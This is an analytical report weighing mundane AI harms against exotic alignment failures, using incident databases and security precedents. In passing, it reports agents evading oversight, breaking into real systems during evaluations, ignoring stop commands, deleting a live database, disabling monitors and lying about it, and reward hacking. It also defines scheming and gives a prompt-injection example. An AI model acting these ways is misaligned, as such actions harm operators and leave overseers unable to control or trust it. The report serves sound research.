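# Whether mundane AI harms argue against prioritizing exotic alignment failures

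## The breach-data argument in computer security and its AI version

AI systems already cause harm in ordinary ways. Fraudsters imitate voices and faces, chatbots invent facts, and companies give software access to data it doesn't need. Some researchers worry more about another kind of failure, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this or resists correction. Alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to prevent such failures. Because most recorded harms are ordinary, some people conclude that alignment failures deserve less money and concern.

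Computer security had this dispute first. Security practitioners often argue that defenders should put less effort into stopping exotic attacks because most recorded breaches had ordinary causes. In this report, "the breach-data argument" refers to that reasoning.

### The argument in computer security

The best-known breach data come from the American telecommunications company Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), now in its 19th edition. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents from October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon counts more than 22,000 of them as breaches, meaning that an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. Excluding breaches that began with an insider's error or misuse of access, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches and by abusing someone's login credentials in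 13%. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability Exploitation Top Breach Entry Point, 2026 Industry-Wide DBIR Finds* (2026), omits this exclusion and gives the 31% as a share of all breaches.

Exploiting a software flaw is usually less exotic than it sounds. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as already exploited by attackers, and the median full repair took 43 days. Attackers who used generative AI to write malicious software mostly rebuilt old tools. In the median case, 55 known programs already did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon advised defenders to make refinements rather than revolutionary changes.

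Security practitioners have good reasons to like this argument. Breach counts give them evidence against following fashion, and Verizon's web page for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* recommends the report to executives and technical teams as a tool to "prioritize security investments". *Lessons for organizations from the Verizon 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a Help Net Security column, criticizes the profession for being absorbed by the newest threats while many organizations still struggle with the basics. A criminal who can exploit an unpatched flaw has no reason to invent a new attack, so common methods stay common for as long as they work. Ordinary repairs also work against both skilled and unskilled intruders.

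The inference is older than Verizon's series. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, from the early 1990s, grew out of a lawsuit in which hundreds of customers sought damages from British banks and building societies over cash-machine withdrawals. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist retained by the customers, interviewed former bank employees and criminals. Designers of cash-machine security had prepared for opponents as skilled at code-breaking as a government signals agency. The frauds Anderson traced came mostly from bank staff who stole cards and PINs, and from banks' blunders in installing and running their equipment. Only two of the technically subtle weaknesses he listed had led to losses, and he thought both could equally count as installation failures. He concluded that most security research was "of marginal relevance to real needs".

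Anderson also warned that low losses might not last. In many countries, he wrote, organized crime had ignored cash machines for years, but once gangs took an interest, the effect was dramatic. He would not have been much surprised to see the Mafia build a machine to search for the banks' encryption keys, and he wanted banks to work out their response beforehand. So in making an early and seemingly influential version of the argument, he also recommended preparing for an attack that nobody had yet recorded.

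A closer precedent for AI comes from the security of machine-learning systems. Researchers have published many attacks that use a model's gradients, which measure how its output changes as its input changes, to find small alterations to the input that fool the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Hyrum S. Anderson and colleagues (2022) observed that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized defences against gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that, for software that detects network intrusions, there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, and that most defences against the technique take substantial resources for little benefit. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence if such attacks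 would be hard to notice.

### Mundane and exotic failures of AI

The AI counterpart of Verizon's data is the incident record, a collection of reported AI harms and near-harms. The AI Incident Database, modelled on transport authorities' accident logs, is among the best known. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it. The database's editors wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that cybersecurity is perhaps the most relevant of the fields that already practise incident reporting.

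A mundane failure is harm from a familiar cause. One cause is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a working system to do harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) includes cases in which fraudsters cheated companies by impersonating their senior executives with deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. Another cause is hallucination, the production of false statements as if they were facts. In several of the paper's cases, someone submitted AI-invented material to a court. Misconfiguration is a wrong setting or permission in an otherwise sound system. For example, a firm might give a scheduling assistant permission to delete files that it only needs to read. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an attacker could use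 invisible text on a web page to make an email assistant forward its user's inbox to a stranger. Plain unreliability is also a mundane cause of harm.

Misalignment is a gap between the aims a system pursues and the aims people intended for it. For example, a customer-service agent trained to shorten calls might learn to make callers give up. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing what was wanted, as when a coding system asked to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests. Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. A model might behave well during evaluation to avoid being retrained, then behave differently once in use. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, though some trackers use the phrase more loosely for any disregard of instructions. Globaia's *Real-world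 incident record* describes a possible case in which about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation, which were supposed to work alone, found one another, organized and broke into a production system.

In this debate, an exotic alignment failure is a kind of misalignment in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend by deceiving people, evading oversight or gaining power. Scheming always qualifies, the agent that wears callers down does not, and reward hacking qualifies only if the system also conceals what it did.

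### Five premises

The security consultancy behind RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026) makes a practitioner's version of the argument for AI. The failures it takes from the AI Incident Database include a transcription tool that inserted fabricated content into medical records and a welfare algorithm that wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit fraud. None of them needed a frontier model or a novel way round a model's safeguards, and RockCyber concludes: "The harm surface is integration and oversight, not model exotica." Its "exotica" are advanced models and new attacks on them, however, and scheming never comes up. Carrying the conclusion across to alignment takes a longer argument, which has five premises:

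1. Most recorded AI harms are mundane.
2. The record is a fair sample of what happens.
3. The future mix, meaning the shares of different causes among incidents, will resemble the past mix.
4. A cause's share of incidents tracks its share of expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.
5. Effort should follow expected loss.

If all five premises hold, mundane failures should get most of the effort. A critic needs to refute only one, although a small error in a premise may shift the conclusion without reversing it.

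Premise 1 looks the safest. Li and colleagues found that most of the generative-AI incidents they studied arose from how people used the systems. But the size of that majority depends on how coders classify incidents with more than one cause. An invented citation, for example, reaches a judge only when a system makes it up and a person fails to check it. Li and colleagues recorded every failure that applied to an incident, while *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of child-related incidents, assigned each incident exactly one, so the same events could yield different mixes under the two rules. "What the AI incident records contain" tests premise 1 against the data, and the section on the AI agent incidents of 2026 examines whether the distinction between mundane and exotic is sound enough to support the premise.

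People who work with incident records already give reasons to doubt the second premise. The child-safety study warns that incident reporting favours events that are acute, legally actionable and easy for the media to grasp over slow or private harms. RockCyber, which relies on the count, calls it "a floor with a known lean". Anderson's cash machine case shows how inaccurate an official record can be when the people who keep it have a stake in it. In June 1992 a British minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the figure went to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. Undercounting weakens the breach-data argument only if the record misses some causes more than others, because a record that missed nine in ten cases of every cause would still show the right mix. Deception is the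 cause with the most obvious reason to be missing, and the section "Whether deceptive failures would show up in incident records" discusses it.

Security data give premise 3 mixed support. According to Verizon's 2026 summary, system intrusion, the category that includes ransomware attacks, rose from 36% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 53% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, while miscellaneous errors fell from 25% to 8%. Exploiting software flaws also overtook stolen credentials for the first time as the leading way in. These are large changes for two years, though defenders already knew about every cause involved. For AI, the best evidence of stability comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a review of incidents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that harm to date "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", since many cases involved simple, single-purpose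 systems. If that remains true, more capable models will not necessarily change the mix. But the economic reason for expecting stability in security, that criminals stick with cheap methods that work, applies to fraud with AI and does not clearly apply to a failure that originates in a model's training. "Whether the mix of incidents changes as AI becomes more capable" tests this premise.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If cause *i* produces *n*ᵢ incidents a year with an average loss of *L*ᵢ, its share of incidents is *n*ᵢ / Σ*n*ⱼ and its share of expected loss is *n*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ*n*ⱼ*L*ⱼ. The two shares agree for every cause only if the average loss is the same for every cause. The argument can survive some inequality, because if 99 incidents in 100 are mundane, exotic ones must cause on average 99 times as much loss before they account for half the total. The question is whether they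 might. In Anderson's banks, a stolen card exposed one account, whereas anyone who obtained the bank's PIN key could forge a card for any customer, so a count of thefts would have been a poor guide to the value of protecting the key. When a cause has no recorded incidents, there are no values of *n*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ to put in the formula, a problem taken up in "The case that catastrophes leave no frequency record".

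Premise 5 is slightly wrong as it stands, though plausible. Effort should go where it reduces expected loss the most, so a small loss that is easy to reduce may deserve more effort than a large one that nobody knows how to reduce. A low count can also result from a defence that works. Few thieves attack a cipher that good engineers have made very hard to break, and that is no reason to weaken it. "The case for putting documented harms first" presents the best defence of premises 4 and 5, and "Whether the two priorities compete for money, people and attention" examines what premise 5 implies for budgets.

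### Three meanings of "prioritize"

People who say that mundane harms should take priority may be making any of three claims, and the premises do not support them equally.

The claim may be about which class of failure should get the larger share of all effort. Anderson meant this when he complained about where most security research went. On this reading, the argument needs premise 4 in nearly full strength, because it compares the total expected losses from the two classes of failure.

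RockCyber tells firms to fund a review step and a definition of what to monitor before they fund a response to the next benchmark record. This is advice about where to spend next, so the totals matter less than what an extra person or dollar would achieve. A company with 95 engineers on fraud and reliability and five on deception by its own models could accept every premise above, agree that fraud deserves the larger team, and still do more good by assigning the next engineer to deception, if the first 95 have already made the easy improvements. But a hospital that runs one transcription tool and has nobody checking its output should hire a checker, whatever it believes about scheming.

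Public attention is the third meaning, and it was the Help Net Security columnist's concern. Attention differs from money because one story can either draw people to a subject or displace another story, so the direction of the effect is an empirical question. Attention also affects premise 2, because an advocate who gets the press to cover deepfake fraud more will find more of it in the record some months later. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

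## What the AI incident records contain

The first premise of the breach-data argument is that most recorded AI harms are mundane. Counts from three of the four relevant public databases support this, though the margins depend on how the events were labeled. The fourth database, run by the OECD, uses labels too broad to test the premise.

### How the four databases collect events

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, is meant to cover AI systems in real-world use. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with news stories as evidence. Editors decide whether to admit it and group all reports about one event under a single numbered entry. In November 2025 the database held 1,256 entries based on 6,163 news reports, about five per entry, according to *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović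 and colleagues, 2026). Some entries also include first-hand documents. For example, the entry on agents that misbehaved during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, includes the institute's own incident report as well as stories from Reuters and the *Washington Post*.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor collects articles from a news-tracking service rather than relying on submissions, and it groups articles that cover the same event. An AI model then labels each event and generates an explanation for the label. An "incident" is an event in which harm occurred, and a "hazard" is one in which harm plausibly could occur. The other labels are complementary information, beneficial use and unrelated. In September 2026 the monitor held more than 17,000 incidents and hazards,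 roughly ten times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database.

Some of that difference arises because the monitor includes many kinds of events. The OECD model labelled an article about export controls on AI chips a hazard because someone could obtain the chips and use them for military purposes. The monitor also lists a warning about AI from China's minister of state security and a plan by Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs. Other entries are the kind of event this debate concerns, such as a face-search service that left more than nine million facial images in an unsecured database. An October 2026 entry describes two OpenAI agents that disabled or weakened internal safety monitors during routine coding work, after which one of them lied about it. That case fits the definition of an exotic alignment failure. But because the total also includes speeches and trade rules, the monitor cannot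 show what share of AI harms is mundane.

The AI Incident Tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model reads the reports on each incident, assigns it to one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains, labels whether the harm was intentional, and rates the severity of ten types of harm. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. Because its coverage depends on what the database's contributors and editors chose to include, its agreement with the database is not independent confirmation.

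*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools, for example by running code, browsing websites or moving money. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, software vulnerability advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record must have a source the team could retrieve and a sentence quoted from it. One curator settled the labels, and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the curator's labels, so the check does not measure whether two people working separately would have agreed.

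Kumar and colleagues' rules exclude deepfakes and tricks that only get a chatbot to produce forbidden text. Their registry therefore leaves out the frauds that make up much of the AI Incident Database, and its mix of incidents reflects a different population.

### What the counts show

The editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted them into ten groups:

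| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
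| Public-sector power and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Fraud, influence operations and sexual images make up 64 of the 148 entries, or 43%. In nearly all of these, a person used a working system to do harm. The exceptions include two reliability failures in the influence group, in which chatbots misjudged genuine images. Exotic failures, if the batch contains any, are most likely to be among the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity. Even if all 11 were exotic, the other 137 would make up 93% of the batch, so the premise holds for these entries.

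It holds for what the editors entered, though, and Atherton warns readers against treating his groups as measures of how often each harm happens. For example, after coming across reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, he looked at local coverage and then worked backwards to find earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Judging by the titles, 14 of the 25 influence entries come from Kosovo. Without them, that group would have 11 entries, the same as agents and cybersecurity.

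The date of an entry is no better a guide to how often incidents happen, because some are entered years later. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021 and a failed earthquake alert from 2023. Entries from the previous quarter covered manipulated videos of Croatian public figures dating back to 2023 and 2024 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

Several agent incidents from late July also missed the cutoff, which fell at entry 1618. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828. In that incident, agents that Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, was running in an evaluation attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. The other four new reports on the front page of the AI Incident Database at the time were about a voice-cloning romance scam in Taiwan, a fake medical endorsement by a Slovenian surgeon, a self-driving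 bus that hit a stone wall, and patient data that researchers had put into AI tools without authorization. Five reports are far too few to estimate a share from, but incidents with ordinary causes were clearly still being reported.

Each entry also counts once, whatever its size. The romance scam, which prosecutors in Taipei allege defrauded more than 20,000 people, is one entry, and so is a single manipulated image of a politician. This is a problem for premise 4 but not for premise 1.

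The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* draws on the same data and supports the premise. In the edition it summarizes, 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those reported for 2025, fell in the domain of malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 concerned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, so this edition predates the tracker's growth to 1,600, and the shares may have changed since.

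The second-largest domain, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", accounts for 22% of incidents. It could include both a robotaxi that drives into a flooded road and an agent that hides what it has done, so 22% is only a rough ceiling on the share of alignment failures. Even if every incident in the domain were exotic and every other incident mundane, 78% of incidents would be mundane.

Only 2% of the tracker's incidents concerned a system before its deployment. Developers do much of their testing for deception and sabotage at that stage, so a database about AI in real-world use will mostly omit what they find, unless a test has effects outside the laboratory or the press reports it.

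The Agent Incident Registry gives the closest result. Kumar and colleagues separate records by how the event came to light, and note whether a real party suffered a consequence:

| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
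| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the 487 records describe something researchers or vendors showed to be possible, and almost none of those involved actual harm. The 184 records with harm are the relevant ones for premise 1. In 87 of these, or 47%, no adversary supplied the trigger. The registry's cases without an attacker include one from July 2025, in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone.

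A safety failure in this sense need not be exotic. The category excludes incidents involving an adversary but does not depend on what the agent was pursuing, so it includes robots and vehicles that simply lost control. Even if all 87 were counted as exotic, which is surely too generous to the premise's critics, the other 97 harmful records would make up 53% of the total, so the premise would narrowly hold.

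Kumar and colleagues stress that their counts do not estimate how often agents fail. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 75 came from one security researcher's website. Actual harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, but the share rises to 31% without that website and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The public site for Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) carries the same caution, that counts reflect who publishes and not who gets attacked. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

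A different choice of sources can reverse the mix of incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes on a model's testing and behaviour, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR also found more than 100 task solutions that it judged to be cheating, or reward hacking. A list like this is unlikely to include deepfake fraud. Someone who knew only METR's list would think that agents mostly fail by misbehaving on their own, whereas the AI Incident Database gives the impression that AI harm is mostly fraud and fabricated text.

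The public lists may also be tiny compared with the private ones. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. A developer's internal cases can't meaningfully be added to harms reported in the press, because they are different units. But the databases support premise 1 only as a claim about public reports, and the majority could look quite different if the companies' own files were included.

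### Sorting eleven agent entries

The 11 entries that Atherton groups under agents and cybersecurity illustrate how much depends on the sorting rule. One possible rule sorts entries into three classes by what started the harm. An entry is attacker-driven if a person set out to do harm or trick the system. It is operator error if the people running or relying on the system made a mistake. It is attributed to the agent if the agent did something its operators had forbidden or had not asked for, and no attacker prompted it.

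The descriptions below follow the database's titles, most of which include words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". The last column gives another class a reasonable person might choose.

| Entry | Event | First choice | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1471 | Advice from an internal Meta agent exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees | Operator | Agent, if nobody asked for the advice |
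| 1497 | Hidden text in a Brazilian labour-court petition tried to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu | Attacker | |
| 1510 | Meta's AI support bot enabled takeovers of prominent Instagram accounts | Attacker | Operator, for giving the bot that power |
| 1534 | A group used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites | Attacker | |
| 1542 | An OpenClaw agent tried to delete a Meta alignment director's emails despite commands to stop | Agent | Operator, for giving it access |
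| 1556 | A user's Morse-code message led a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens | Attacker | Operator, for letting strangers instruct the bot |
| 1578 | Ransomware driven by a language model targeted a company's live database | Attacker | |
| 1586 | An intruder used AI-assisted methods to break into a cloud account for extortion | Attacker | |
| 1587 | A security company's AI-assisted threat report led to the blocking of another firm's web domains | Operator | |
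| 1604 | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's live systems during a cybersecurity evaluation | Agent | Operator, for weak containment |
| 1613 | Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites during an evaluation | Agent | Operator, for weak containment |

The first classification gives six attacker-driven entries, two operator errors and three in which the agent acted on its own. Under a stricter rule, the operator is the cause whenever they gave a system too much access or contained it too weakly. This moves entries 1510, 1542, 1556, 1604 and 1613 to operator error, leaving four attacker-driven entries, seven operator errors and none in which the agent acted on its own. If only the doubtful Meta case is changed from the first classification, the agent's total rises to four. Agents acting on their own therefore account for zero to 36%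 of the 11 entries, depending on the classification, or zero to about 3% of the whole batch of 148.

*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that industry critics blame many of the break-ins by AI agents on security lapses at the companies that built them. Better containment is often the most practical way to prevent a repeat. But weak containment explains only how an agent was able to get out, not why it tried. Incidents labeled as operator error tend to be closed before anyone asks that question.

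One entry from after the July cutoff shows how complicated this can get. During an evaluation that Anthropic ran with a security company called Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's systems because the company's web domain matched a fictional target's. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists 16 reports on the case. Whoever set up the exercise made a mistake with the name, but whether the model's attack on a real business counts against it depends on what it could tell about its target at the time.

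An entry in the agent column may not be an exotic failure. An email agent that ignores commands to stop might be evading control, or it might just have lost track of the commands. An investigator would need the agent's logs and a record of its reasoning to tell which, and press reports seldom include them. The public record can show that mundane causes predominate among the 148 entries, but it often can't show which kind of failure occurred in the three or four that matter most to the case for prioritizing exotic failures.

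### How the word "misaligned" changes the result

The chatbot entries are also hard to classify. One records an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a Californian man's delusions before he attempted suicide. If a chatbot has learned to please its users when its developers wanted it to help them, it is misaligned in the ordinary technical sense, although it isn't deceiving anybody or evading oversight. Counting all 11 chatbot entries as misalignment, along with the four agent entries in the most generous count, would give 15 of 148, or 10%. The figure can therefore be several times higher when the test is "misaligned" rather than "exotic".

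De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues report that misaligned AI caused 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 84%. They call a system misaligned when it performs a task with traits that differ from the ones workers would have preferred. Premise 1 uses the word in a different sense, so their finding doesn't overturn it for the workplace.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the workplace cases among the 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which gave 286. They kept the 214 that involved at least one task from a list of 171 work tasks. For each task, workers who knew it well had rated which traits an AI system should have, choosing between 12 pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative. GPT-5 then read the news reports and classed an incident as misalignment if, for any pair, it judged that the AI showed the trait workers did not want and that the incident would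 not have happened if the AI had shown the preferred one.

The high figure comes from the second question. In 59% of the misaligned tasks, the AI was "basic" and workers wanted it to be "precise". A more precise system would have avoided almost any error, so almost any error passes the test. In the legal sector, a common mismatch was an "imaginative" system that invented court cases for lawyers who wanted a practical one. The same fabricated citations appear elsewhere as hallucinations. The trait pair closest to deception contrasted being polite, even if somewhat less honest, with speaking plainly. Excessive politeness accounted for 0.4% of the tasks.

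The study also has a result that cuts against reading its "misaligned" in the alignment researchers' sense. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues surveyed 197 developers as well as the workers. In 293 of the 378 misaligned task cases, they judged that the developers were responsible, because developers preferred a trait that workers did not want. In other words, the system had a trait its makers wanted. An exotic alignment failure requires the opposite, so about three-quarters of these cases point away from it. (The developers in the survey were not the people who had built the systems, so their preferences are only a proxy.)

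None of this makes the definition wrong for its purpose, which is to help designers build tools that suit their users. Two of the researchers also reviewed GPT-5's labels on 100 incidents and agreed closely with it and with each other. This shows that GPT-5 applied the definition consistently, but not that the definition picks out the failures that worry people about advanced AI. Using the 84% in an argument about scheming would mean citing a finding about imprecise software.

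Broader schemes have the same gap. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, sort incident databases under three headings: security incidents in which the AI system is the target, misuse by people who intend harm, and unintentional accidents and failures. An agent that covertly disables its monitor fits none of them well. It would presumably be classed as an accident, alongside misread road signs, because no human intended the harm.

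### How reliably people and models apply the labels

Even with agreed definitions, two careful readers may classify the same incident differently. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that tested this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents from the original reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. The team compared eight language models against those labels.

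For graded labels, such as how severe a harm was, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ)

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first reviewer graded *i* and the second graded *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is proportional to (*i* − *j*)², so a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

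The two reviewers' agreement score was 0.31 for severity, or "fair" on the usual scale, meaning that their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. For the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, it was 0.56, or "moderate". The severity score is based on 100 ratings, because the 10 incidents were each rated for 10 types of harm. For labels with one rating per incident, changing a single incident moves the rate of exact agreement by 10 percentage points. The 10 incidents were also chosen for variety, with one from every domain and a second from each of the three most common, so the scores may not carry over to a typical batch.

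Several of the models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause, though the human level for severity was only 0.31. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance at first. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five sets of labels. This test used the same 10 incidents that the team had used to improve the instructions, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on other incidents. The team plans a larger trial with some incidents held back, and intends to reclassify the whole database afterwards, which could change the 35% and 57% figures for malicious actors.

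The tracker also requires the model to assign each incident to only one of seven domains, and the team has suggested scoring the relevance of all seven instead. Under the current rule, when a support bot hands an account to a fraudster, the domain shares include either the fraud or the bot's failure, but not both.

These problems are tolerable for premise 1. The models agreed with the consensus on an incident's domain about as well as the human reviewers agreed with each other, and the mundane majority in the AI Incident Database is too large for a few misplaced entries to reverse. Severity is a worse problem for the breach-data argument, because premise 4 requires weighting incidents by the loss they caused. The two experts reached only fair agreement on severity, even though they read the same reports under the same instructions.

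## The case for putting documented harms first

The breach-data argument starts from counts, but most of the best-known people who want documented harms to come first give other reasons. They say that documented harms have victims, testable remedies, and causes that investigators can establish. They also say that engineers learn from recurring failures, that attention to hypothetical systems comes at the expense of people whom existing systems already hurt, and that defences spread across society help regardless of what caused the harm. These reasons do not all lead to the same priorities. The clearest use of counts comes from an older dispute about attacks on machine learning.

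### A precedent from machine-learning security

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a seminar in July 2022, where participants from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess. To check, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used gradients and found none. They then looked beyond press reports, using a security company's data from a working detector of phishing websites, which are fake pages built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The researchers went through these by hand and found that the vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

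Evidence about the resources attacks require supports the same conclusion. In a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a detector, teams tried to use as few queries, or trial submissions, as possible. The winners needed only 320 queries but were the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Attacks evidently take time as well as queries, yet of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers choose the method that takes fewer resources and that defenders therefore prioritize the likeliest threats.

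This reasoning works well for phishing because premise 4 nearly holds there. A fake bank page steals the same passwords whether its maker got it past the filter with a crude trick or with calculus, so the more common method causes more of the loss. There is no similar reason to treat a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that evades its developer's control as equally harmful.

The database search is weaker evidence than the phishing data. Reporters covering a successful scam seldom know how it beat the filter, so the database might well contain no gradient attacks even if some had occurred. The phishing sample is also incomplete because it held only pages that left the detector unsure. It would have excluded any attack that made the detector confident a fake page was genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and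 called for forensic research that could settle the matter.

Later work has supported the conclusion without adding much evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Among the problems it identifies are that some cases were demonstrations by academics who meant no harm, and that some attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, has more mixed findings. All six of the most studied kinds of attack could apply to systems in industry, but researchers often assume that attackers have information they would seldom get. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* claims that no real intruder is known to have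 used gradients, but it bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors.

The cost of attacks may have changed more than the evidence has. Apruzzese's team assumed that an attacker's time is expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI said its models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw along the way. This technique differs from computing gradients, and no criminal chose it. But if software can do skilled work cheaply, criminals have less reason to stick with crude tricks.

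### Victims, causes and remedies

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue from case studies rather than counts. They compare real events with each of three categories from an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which classifies AI accidents by where the technical design went wrong.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was distracted by a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review how operators had behaved on the road but rarely did, and it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". AI safety researchers might call this "absent supervision", in which nobody is in a position to intervene, but Uber did have an oversight system. Tesla's Autopilot software was what researchers call safely interruptible, since the driver could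 override it, but in a fatal 2016 crash the driver relied on it too heavily to react in time. In both cases a safety mechanism existed, but people failed to use it properly.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers must check their lists of safety problems against real cases, or they will misjudge how engineers and users behave. AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* similarly compares the hypothetical benefits the industry promises with a history of AI deployments that made people's lives worse.

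When people know what causes a harm, they can also work on fixing it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it had a clue that it would lack when doctors needed a warning. Once someone finds a fault like this, engineers can remove the input and test the tool again. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have also co-written a proposal to measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. That would give developers a number to improve for unreliability, a common mundane failure.

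This strand of the argument doesn't depend on the counts, since one well-investigated crash can establish a cause. However, it favours documented failures, and those are no longer all mundane. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim, and outside investigators have published findings on how it happened, so by Raji and Dobbe's standard it now deserves study just as the Uber crash did. The strand also favours the failures that are easiest to investigate. Ease of investigation can be a good reason to spend the next dollar on them, but it isn't evidence about which harms are largest.

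### Catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk

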